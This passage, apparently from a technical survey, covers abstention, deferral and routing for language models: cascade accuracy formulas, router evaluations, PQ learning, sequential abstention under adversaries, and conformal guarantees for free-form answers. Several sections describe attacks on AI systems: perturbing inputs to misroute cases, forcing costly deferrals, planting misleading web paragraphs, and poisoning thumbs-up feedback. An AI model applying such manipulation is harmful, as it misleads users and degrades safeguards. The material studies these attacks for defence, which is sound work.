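Companies use deferral between language models mainly to save money. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) distinguishes routers, which choose a model before any model has generated text, from cascades, which run a cheap model first and use its answer to decide whether to escalate the question to a stronger one.

Escalating is worthwhile only if the stronger model is likely to do better. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested two Gemma 3 models, with about 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems. Their reported accuracies imply this breakdown:

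| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

A perfect abstention rule for the small model would decline 62.8% of the problems, while a perfect deferral rule would escalate only the 20.0% that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right.

They used the semantic entropy of ten answers sampled from the small model as the signal. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.871 for finding the small model's errors but 0.734 for finding the errors that the large model would fix. Still, escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for using the large model on every problem.

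Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, explains why finding errors is not enough. For a two-model cascade, the accuracy gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and strong models. A₁ is the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for predicting whether its own answer is right, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting whether the strong model's answer is right. A confidence score that only detects hard questions raises both A₁ and A₂, so much of the benefit cancels out.

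With Pishehvar and colleagues' figures (A₁ = 0.871, A₂ = 0.639), the formula gives an average gain of 5.2 points, close to the average of about 5.3 points they measured across different escalation rates. If the score had predicted the large model's success as well as the small model's, the formula would give a loss of 0.6 points. Bouchard found the same effect with simulated scores on a mathematics benchmark. As the scores came to reflect difficulty shared by all the models, the gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, even though A₁ stayed at 0.90.

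With real confidence scores, Bouchard's two-model cascades were 2.1–8.2 points more accurate than the best single model affordable at the same budget, on average across five benchmarks and nine scores. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing. Part of the gain from using two models doesn't require a good confidence score. If the budget is halfway between the two models' prices, the best affordable single model may be the cheaper one, but choosing between them at random could send half the queries to the more expensive one.

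Commercial routers do badly against that coin flip. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, in 14 settings on 800 questions, with a coin flip between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same average cost. The routers were 1.0–10.5 points less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of the 14 settings. Even when the coin flip could use only the models available to a given router, no router beat it. Wang and colleagues' own router, which sends harder questions to the stronger model, did no better than random.

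They also found that a strong model helps most on moderately hard questions. Escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave 6.3 points more accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth, because both models usually failed on the hardest. Wang and colleagues consider it a flaw that standard evaluations discourage routers from escalating the hardest questions. The deferral rule supports the standard evaluations here, since escalating a question adds cost without benefit when the stronger model also gets it wrong. It is better to abstain on those questions or ask a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a cascade in which the large model abstains if its uncertainty remains high.

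The signal for deferring can be expensive or uninformative. Pishehvar and colleagues' cascade cost 39% more than always calling the large model when it drew ten answers from the small one, assuming that cost is proportional to the number of parameters. With five answers, it could match or beat the large model at a lower cost. The entropy of the small model's next-word probabilities is a cheaper signal, but *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that it was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, so no threshold could separate them.

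### Routers on unfamiliar questions

A router can look accurate because most of its test questions are easy. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest of four models was the right choice for about 79% of familiar test questions. The router had learned to pick that model almost every time, so it chose correctly for 78.7% of them. It made 621 mistakes by picking a model that was too weak and only one by picking a model stronger than needed. On the medical benchmark MedQA, its accuracy fell to 39.2%.

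Some types of shift reduce accuracy much more than others. *LLM Router* (2026) tested a router that reads a model's internal activations while the model processes a question. Accuracy fell by 0.74 points when the router was trained on science and technology questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. It fell by 11.43 points when Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, was removed from the training data and the test included such questions.

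The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) found that few routing studies test for shift. It also warns that routers become outdated when the available models change, which is the same problem that departing experts cause. If a provider replaces the strong model with a cheaper version that is worse at law, a router trained on the old model will keep sending legal questions to its replacement.

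### Attacks on the deferral decision

An attacker can manipulate the deferral rule's choice without altering any of the agents. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks that make small changes to the input. An untargeted attack makes the rule choose a worse agent. A targeted attack sends the case to a particular agent, such as a specialist who earns a fee per case and shares it with the attacker. Attackers can also raise the cost of running a cascade. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes how lowering a cheap model's confidence makes the system call the expensive model more often.

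Montreuil and colleagues propose a defense called SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral). It trains the deferral rule with an ordinary surrogate loss plus a penalty on how much the rule's relative scores for the agents can change when the input changes slightly. The table compares SARD with earlier two-stage methods, using accuracy for CIFAR-100, a standard object-detection score for Pascal VOC, and prediction error (lower is better) for house prices.

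| Benchmark | Method | No attack | Untargeted attack | Most damaging targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Earlier | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Pascal VOC | Earlier | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| Pascal VOC | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| House prices | Earlier | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| House prices | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

SARD clearly helps under attack, but on CIFAR-100 it lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when there is no attack. Judged by average accuracy alone, it is worth using on that dataset only if more than about 15% of inputs carry the untargeted attack. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy to prevent a few disastrous misallocations.

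The theory covers every change to the input up to a fixed size, measured by a norm. It bounds how far the rule's worst-case deferral loss can be from the best achievable, given how well training went, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. The bound for the loss that SARD minimizes compares that loss with the minimum of a different, never larger loss. The gap may therefore stay above zero even after perfect training, which weakens the bound.

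The guarantee also assumes that the attack leaves the agents' own answers unchanged. That is plausible for a doctor looking at a scan with invisible alterations, but much less so for a language model reading a planted paragraph, which can mislead both the deferral rule and the model that receives the question. Such a paragraph is also not a small change in the theorem's sense, and Montreuil and colleagues ran no tests on text. The result therefore gives little protection to an AI agent that reads web pages and must decide whether to act or escalate to a person.

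## Theorems for shifted and adversarially chosen inputs

Suppose a developer has certified that a system's selective risk is at most 1%. An attacker tries questions until the system answers one wrongly, then sends that question repeatedly. The system's confidence is the same each time, so it keeps giving a wrong answer. If half of the accepted questions now come from the attacker, selective risk is about 50%. The certificate still holds for questions like those in the calibration set, but it doesn't cover the attacker's.

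A stricter threshold helps only if it removes every accepted error, since the attacker needs just one. The same is true of any selector that the developer fixes before seeing the questions. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond Perturbations* with SelectiveNet, an image classifier with a built-in selector, which they trained on eight lower-case letters. Half of their test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was near-copies of a few misclassified images, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and a reported 76.78% on the adversarial test set. The second figure is too high to be a share of the whole set, so it probably describes only the near-copies. SelectiveNet handled a natural shift well, declining 46% of the images and having an error rate of 0.81% when capital letters replaced the near-copies.

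Repetition can also happen without an attacker. A classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may label one COVID-19 scan as normal and then receive thousands of similar scans.

### PQ learning

Each repeated question looks harmless alone, but the repetition is obvious to anyone who sees the questions together. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner a batch of deployment inputs, without their right answers, before it decides which to decline. In this setting, which they call PQ learning, the learner gets n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution Q, which can be any distribution. One unknown rule f, from a known family, determines the right answer to every input from either distribution.

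The learner outputs a predictor and a selector. With probability at least 1 − δ, they must meet two conditions:

- The system answers at most a share ε of the inputs from Q wrongly.
- The system declines at most a share ε of the inputs from P.

It may seem odd to limit abstention on P when users are sending inputs from Q. But if Q has nothing in common with the training data, a safe system has to decline all of it, so no useful limit on Q could hold in general. The limit on P still implies one that depends on the size of the shift:

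abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If it is 0.4, a system that declines 2% of inputs from P may decline up to 42% of inputs from Q. The error limit counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so it isn't a limit on selective risk. If this system answers 2% of all inputs from Q wrongly and declines 42%, its selective risk is 2 ÷ 58, or 3.4%.

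The formula can be very loose. Suppose the share of Welsh questions grows from a sixth to a half and nothing else changes. The distance is then a third, so the formula allows 35% abstention. But no question has become more than three times as common, so the system can decline at most three times 2%, or 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this tighter limit for all inputs whose frequency has grown by no more than a given factor. The limit does not cover new kinds of input, and most of the abstentions may fall on a group that is missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning as a substitute for collecting data on such a group.

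### How Rejectron decides what to decline

In one example, the inputs are numbers on a line, and the right answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" elsewhere. If the training data include some "yes" examples, the learner can avoid all mistakes by declining to answer in the gaps between the outermost "yes" examples and their nearest "no" neighbours.

If every training example is a "no", the true interval could lie in any gap between them. El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free learner would have to decline every new number, because a tiny interval could surround any of them. A PQ learner also uses the locations of the deployment inputs. It declines the inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them and answers "no" to the rest. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the batch. If an attacker concentrates more than k inputs in one gap,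 the learner declines them.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other families of rules:

1. Find a rule h in the family that fits all the training examples.
2. Search the family for an alternative rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, decline every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
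4. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule f fits the training data too, so it is always one of the possible alternatives. When the search stops, h can therefore disagree with f on at most a share ε of the batch. Rejectron never declines a training example, which is why it rarely declines new inputs from P.

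The size of the guarantee depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For intervals, d is 2. An interval can produce any combination of labels on two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one. Rejectron's abstention rate on P is at most

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

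and its error rate on Q is at most 2ε*. For intervals with δ = 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee at most 13% abstention and 26% errors. A million of each reduce those figures to 1.5% and 3.1%.

Without a shift, the error rate of a rule that fits the training data shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times the data instead of twice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d, there are a family and a pair of distributions for which no learner can bring the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

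A similar guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier h and the algorithm, and who may replace any of the deployment inputs. But the attacker can't change the right answers and must commit to a batch of inputs before Rejectron chooses which to decline.

Noise weakens all these results. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8). With η at 2%, for example, no learner can guarantee that both are below 5%.

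### Abstention at a fixed cost

PQ learning limits errors and abstentions separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, go back to Chow's costs, where a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and works out how much each way of abstaining would cost if that rule were the true one. It then picks the way of abstaining whose worst case is cheapest. The expected cost per deployment input is at most

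c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

For intervals with 10,000 examples, a distance of 0.4 and c = 0.1, this is 0.046. The PQ guarantee above allows up to 26% errors and 53% abstention, for a loss of up to 0.31, which is worse than the loss of 0.1 from abstaining on everything.

The √(d/n) term disappears because the algorithm minimizes the cost on the deployment inputs directly and places no separate limit on abstention under P. The new guarantee also covers only the expected cost. Kalai and Kanade show that a high-probability version must include a term of order c/√n.

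If an attacker replaces some of the inputs, the first term becomes c times the share replaced. The system then does as well as if someone had told it which inputs to decline, because declining exactly the replaced inputs is one of the options the algorithm compares, and the option it picks has a worst case at least as good. With 5% of inputs replaced and c = 0.1, the attack adds at most 0.005 to the average loss.

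### How long the computation takes

Rejectron's step 2 requires finding the rule that makes the fewest errors on an arbitrary set of labelled examples, which is computationally hard even for some very simple families of rules. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) found an algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, that needs only a reliable learner, a weaker tool that almost never raises a false alarm but may miss some cases. Slice-and-Dice separates the inputs that h labels "yes" from those it labels "no". Within each group, it trains reliable learners to recognize deployment inputs that don't look like training inputs, and declines to answer on the inputs they flag. Kalai and Kanade also proved that any PQ learner can be turned into a reliable learner, so no weaker tool would be enough.

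Evidence suggests that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning, but this hasn't been proved. A conjunction, such as "fever and cough and no vaccination", is easy to learn when the data don't shift. But a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would give a fast ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Researchers have tried for decades to find a fast DNF learner without success.

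PQ learning is easier when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several families of classifiers, including flat boundaries between two labels when the training inputs follow a bell curve. Without such an assumption, researchers believe that learning flat boundaries in D dimensions takes time exponential in √D. For DNF formulas with s conjunctions over D yes-or-no variables, the 2024 method takes time of about D to the power √s.

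Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduced that exponent to the order of (log s)², for training inputs spread uniformly over all combinations of the variables. With a million conjunctions, √s is 1,000 and (ln s)² is about 190, although both bounds leave out constants. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn a classifier from the training examples, and separate the inputs by the label it gives them.
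2. Within each part, look for a low-degree polynomial whose total over the accepted deployment inputs is much larger than the training data would suggest.
3. Decline the inputs on which that polynomial is above a threshold. Choose the threshold so that the declined region holds at least R times as large a share of the deployment inputs as of the training inputs.
4. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

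Since every declined region is at least R times as common in deployment as in training, the system declines at most about 1/R of the training distribution. A larger R means fewer unnecessary abstentions but makes the result more sensitive to noise. For R = 20, the abstention limit is 5%. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of the training inputs, the error limit is about 4% plus that rule's error rate in deployment. If it is wrong on 1% of them, the 4% rises to 40%, which makes the limit useless for most purposes.

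### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A chatbot usually can't wait for a batch of questions before it answers the first. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied prediction over a sequence of T rounds. In each round, an adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets one be drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains without knowing where the input came from, and then sees the right answer. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

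Suppose the right answer is "yes" above an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. A learner that must always answer can be wrong in every round, because the adversary can keep choosing inputs between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner abstains in that gap and never makes a mistake. It wrongly declines at most about 28 natural inputs in a million rounds (2 ln T for T rounds), because each natural example tends to narrow the gap.

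For other families, abstaining whenever the label is uncertain can mean abstaining nearly always, so the learner has to risk some mistakes. If it knows the distribution of natural inputs, it can measure the remaining uncertainty as the probability that k random natural inputs could still take every combination of labels. For each new input, it calculates how much of that probability would remain if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". If at least 60% would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. A mistake then cuts the remaining uncertainty by at least 40%, which limits the number of mistakes. The learner rarely abstains on natural inputs, because for most of them at least one label would remove much of the uncertainty.

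The expected number of mistakes is at most d² ln T, and the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 6d, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects. For intervals (d = 2) over a million rounds, these bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 wrongful abstentions.

Knowing the distribution of natural inputs is a strong requirement, and dropping it weakens the guarantees. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives an algorithm for any family of bounded VC dimension that keeps both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to the order of T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on VC dimension. That is about 32,000 of each in a million rounds, before constants. The paper also proves that, for one family of VC dimension 1, any learner can be forced to make at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions in expectation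 over a million rounds.

Their general result assumes an adversary who chooses all the injected inputs in advance, but a real attacker can watch the system's replies and adapt. Yu and Blanchard prove similar guarantees against adaptive adversaries for some families, including flat boundaries. It is an open question whether such guarantees are possible for every family of bounded VC dimension.

### Learning from thumbs-up feedback

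All the guarantees so far assume that the right answer follows a rule from a known family. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops that assumption and adjusts only the confidence threshold. An adversary chooses each question and its right answer, and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far. The system draws a threshold at random from a list, using probabilities that it updates after every round, and the adversary doesn't know which threshold it will draw. If the system's confidence in its answer reaches the threshold, it answers, and the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Otherwise, it abstains and learns nothing about whether the answer was right.

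ExAUL assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and slightly more than the target selective risk r* to abstaining. This is Chow's loss with c = r* + 1/√T. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have produced the same answer and feedback, so ExAUL uses that one round to update all of them.

Regret is the system's total cost minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. One threshold on the list is so high that the system would always abstain, so the best threshold costs no more than abstaining in every round. Rearranging this comparison gives

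selective risk ≤ r* + 1/√T + regret / number of answers

Lee and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T, up to a factor that depends on the number of thresholds. So if the system keeps answering a reasonable share of questions, its selective risk approaches the target or falls below it.

Repeating the question from the start of this section no longer works indefinitely, because each thumbs-down makes high thresholds more likely. But convergence is slow. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound is 7.5 percentage points above the target if the system answers everything and 14.4 points above it if the system answers half. After a million questions, the bound is still 1.3 points above the target if the system answers everything.

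Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, with a smaller GPT model providing the feedback. They mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and set a target of 10% over 60,000 rounds. This table gives selective risk when the mix stayed constant throughout:

| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
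| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The misses are within what the theorem allows for a sequence of this length. The average also combines very different results from the two sources. Selective risk was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA whatever the mix, so people who asked the harder questions never got the 10% error rate. In another test, a language model played an adversary that could see ExAUL's past decisions. It first asked only difficult questions, which made the system abstain more, and then added easy questions on which the system was underconfident. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target.

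The guarantee applies to thumbs-down feedback, the system's only evidence of error. A wrong answer counts as right if the user approves it. An attacker could therefore approve wrong answers to keep the threshold low, or reject good ones to make the system abstain for everyone. In a check on about 4,300 responses to Natural Questions, the model that supplied the feedback disagreed with human judgments 8.3% of the time, which is large relative to the 10% target.

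### Agents that can stop

An AI agent takes a series of actions, and one bad action can put it in a situation that its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to a policy that imitates an expert and may stop partway through a task. The learner has recordings of both the situations the expert encountered and the actions the expert took in a training environment, but only of the situations in the new environment. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows the road but not the steering commands.

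The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every policy in a given family that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It picks one policy to act and a small group of others as validators. The agent stops the first time a validator would take a different action from the acting policy.

A small group is enough by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most 5% of the time. Combined with a result from game theory, this gives a way to choose validators that works against any challenger in the pool, including the expert's own policy.

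For deterministic policies, the agent's chance of stopping in the training environment shrinks in proportion to √(log |Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the family and n is the number of recordings of each kind. The extra cost it incurs in the new environment before stopping, compared with the expert, shrinks at the same rate. The number of steps in a task affects these quantities only through the task's maximum total cost and the size of the family. Running Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, or 10,000 for a task with 100 steps.

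Stopping can also mean deferring to an expert, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver. Goel, Pei and Wang prove a further guarantee for this case, which also counts losses after the expert takes over. An agent that handed over control just before an unavoidable crash would not meet it.

Language models usually sample their words at random, and the guarantees need more data for random policies. The number of labelled recordings must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε³, instead of 1/ε² for deterministic policies. The theorem also assumes that the new environment behaves as it did when the expert's recordings were made. This assumption is reasonable for roads in another city, but not for web pages that an attacker rewrites after learning how the agent behaves.

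### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The methods ask for different things:

| Method | What it sees in deployment | Can the right answer change? | Needs a family of rules of bounded complexity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron and fixed-cost abstention | A batch of inputs without right answers | No | Yes |
| Abstention with injected inputs | Each input, then its right answer | No | Yes |
| SeqRejectron | Recordings of an expert without the actions | Slightly, with a weaker guarantee | Yes |
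| ExAUL | Each question, then feedback on answers given | Yes | No |

**Unlabelled deployment data** is the easiest requirement to meet. Companies that run chatbots log what users ask, and a job that processes a million documents overnight has its whole batch in advance. For live conversations, a provider could still run Rejectron on each day's questions and flag doubtful answers afterwards. This would help someone writing a report over several weeks, but the flag would come too late for someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine that morning. The log also contains only past attacks, so an attacker who finds a new error can exploit it until the next run.

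Whenever Japan's prime minister changes, the question about who holds the office breaks the assumption that an input's right answer stays the same, and Rejectron gives no grounds for declining it. Adding the date to the input formally restores the assumption, but then the question with any new date is unlike anything in the training data.

Altering a document, for example by planting a page about *Starlight Reverie*, doesn't change the right response to the question, so the assumption holds. But the family must contain a rule that gives the right answer whatever is on the page, and to do that the rule must encode which books exist.

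**A family of bounded complexity.** This assumption fits language models worst. Knowing who wrote one novel is little help in working out who wrote another. A family that allows for every combination of answers to N unrelated yes-or-no questions has a VC dimension of N. For a million such facts, Rejectron's formula requires about 20 billion labelled examples, far more than the million answers needed to look up every fact, to guarantee 10% abstention on familiar inputs and 20% errors on new ones.

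A developer could instead leave the language model unchanged and learn a simple rule that predicts whether its answer is right. The rule might use ten measurements, such as the model's confidence and the agreement among several sampled answers. A linear rule with ten inputs has a VC dimension of only 11, so it needs a manageable amount of data. But no such rule predicts errors perfectly. If the best one is wrong 10% of the time, the lower bound for noisy problems rules out any guarantee that keeps both errors and abstentions below 11%.

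The simple rule also brings back the problem of a changing right answer, because it depends on high confidence meaning the same thing in deployment as in training. A planted page can make the model confident in a false answer. The measurements then look the same as they do for a correct answer, so a learner that has only those measurements can't distinguish the two.

Most of these theorems also treat each answer as either right or wrong. But a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen claims, only some of them true, and withholding the whole reply would discard the true ones too.

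## Theorems for free-form text

Guaranteeing an error rate for free-form text requires first defining what counts as an error. A model might answer the question of who plays Draco Malfoy with "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton." If the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies", a program that checks whether the two strings match will mark the reply wrong, even though it is correct. A longer reply can also be partly right, for example about an actor's films but not their birthplace.

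Researchers have built four main kinds of guarantee, and each one limits something different:

| What the user receives | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|
| Several sampled answers | The chance that none of them is acceptable |
| One answer or an abstention | The share of all questions that get a wrong answer |
| One answer or an abstention | Selective risk |
| A long answer with doubtful claims removed | The chance that any remaining claim is false |

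All four need calibration questions that resemble the ones the system will meet in use.

### Sampling a set of answers

Ordinary conformal prediction scores every candidate answer, which is impossible when any text is a candidate. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead build a set of answers by sampling from the model one at a time. They discard an answer if the model gave it too low a probability or if it is too similar to one already in the set. They stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

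This method uses three thresholds, and the developer tests many combinations of them on the calibration set, using binomial probabilities and a correction for the number of combinations. If no combination passes, the system abstains from the whole task. Otherwise, the developer chooses a combination that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the chosen combination produces a set containing an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions.

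If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would give a 92% chance of at least one acceptable answer. But if the model doesn't know the answer, more samples won't help, so strict targets may be impossible to meet.

In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the model writes three reports on a chest X-ray. The first two mention problems that the image doesn't show, and the third is acceptable. The guarantee covers the three as a set, so a radiologist still has to work out which one to trust. Someone who asked a chatbot a question because they didn't know the answer would have trouble choosing.

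### Giving one answer or none

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take the model's default answer, sample ten more, and ask the model how many of them match it. The system abstains if there are too few matches. Its threshold is the lowest one for which

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where w is the number of wrong answers that the system would give to the n calibration questions. With 999 questions and a 5% target, it may give up to 49 wrong answers. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. A bound that held for 95% of calibration sets would allow only about 38 wrong answers.

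The rule needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, can rise with the threshold because a stricter threshold may remove proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. The rule therefore limits wrong answers only as a share of all questions. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% target, even though 25% of its answers are wrong. Checking for agreement also doesn't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

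The Draco Malfoy example comes from *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which bounds selective risk itself. The paper adapts Geifman and El-Yaniv's method by replacing exact matching with entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. People labelled some of the answers, a classifier labelled the rest, and the bound allows for the classifier's mistakes.

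Lee and colleagues set a target selective risk of 25% with 98% confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 73% of a set of real search queries, with a selective risk of 15.9%, and the weaker Alpaca-7B answered 32%, with a selective risk of 6.9%. With exact matching, GPT-3.5 answered only 53–55% of the questions, and the procedure couldn't certify the target.

Researchers disagree about which direction of entailment to use. Lee and colleagues require the model's answer to entail the reference, while Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, require the reference to entail the answer. Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born and the reference is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is right by Mohri and Hashimoto's definition but too vague to be right by Lee and colleagues'. If the model names the farm correctly and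 then adds an invented story about the midwife, its answer is right by Lee and colleagues' definition but wrong by Mohri and Hashimoto's.

Lee and colleagues don't always apply their definition strictly. They list a reply that dates a film to 2008 as correct, even though it doesn't entail the reference answer, 25 December 2008.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method keeps the parts of a long answer that are probably right. It works as follows:

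1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other sampled answers.
3. Check which claims are true. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, at or above which no false claim survives.
4. Sort the n safe thresholds and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off q.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, and remove every claim that doesn't score above q.
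6. Merge the remaining claims into readable text.

Here is an invented biography of a journalist, with invented scores:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She is a Canadian journalist | 0.95 | Yes |
| She wrote for a national newspaper | 0.88 | Yes |
| She was born in Toronto | 0.71 | No |
| She taught at a university | 0.64 | Yes |
| She won a literary prize in 1998 | 0.30 | No |

The highest-scoring false claim is the birthplace, so the lowest safe threshold for this biography is 0.71. Suppose there are 99 calibration biographies and α is 10%. The cut-off is then the 90th smallest safe threshold, say 0.80. If the journalist's biography were a new answer, the system would keep its first two claims and remove the two false ones, along with the true claim about teaching. If α were 20%, the cut-off would be the 80th smallest safe threshold, say 0.68, and the false birthplace would remain.

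A false claim survives only if the new answer's own safe threshold is above q. This happens with probability at most α, by the same ranking argument as in ordinary conformal prediction.

The standard is strict because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as an error. If an answer has 20 claims with independent errors, each claim must be about 99.5% likely to be true for the answer to have a 90% chance of having no errors.

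Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and checked the claims by hand. About a quarter of the biographies had no unsupported claims at first, and removing about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On search queries and mathematics problems, removing about a quarter and a tenth of the claims, respectively, raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points. Because there were so few examples, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits of the data.

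The proof assumes that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims. Even when this holds, deleting claims can change what an answer conveys. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4's answer listed four people called John Estes, with a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. The remaining claims were true, but a reader who wanted the football player would no longer know that the name was ambiguous.

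### Keeping more of the answer

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds on average over prompts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested it on thousands of biographies written by GPT-3.5 and found that false claims remained more often when the subject's Wikipedia page had few readers. Their method builds on *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* to give each chosen group of prompts its own guarantee. It keeps fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones. The confidence scores were so weak on this dataset that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography in their main tests.

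They also learned a better confidence score by combining four existing ones. On medical questions with a 90% target, the new score raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Because this still removes most of the text, they also propose lowering the target when an answer would otherwise lose too much. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee meant removing nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer.

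The user sees the lower figure, and the method ensures that such figures are accurate on average. On the medical questions, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, with stated probabilities between 50% and 85%. Whether such an answer is better than abstaining depends on the reader. A doctor may find a draft useful even if it has a 37% chance of containing an error, but a patient may be unable to find the error.

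The guarantee can also allow for changes in the mix of prompts if the developer specifies the possible changes in advance. Other kinds of shift fall outside the theorem, and only experiments can show how much they matter.

### Why an empty answer passes

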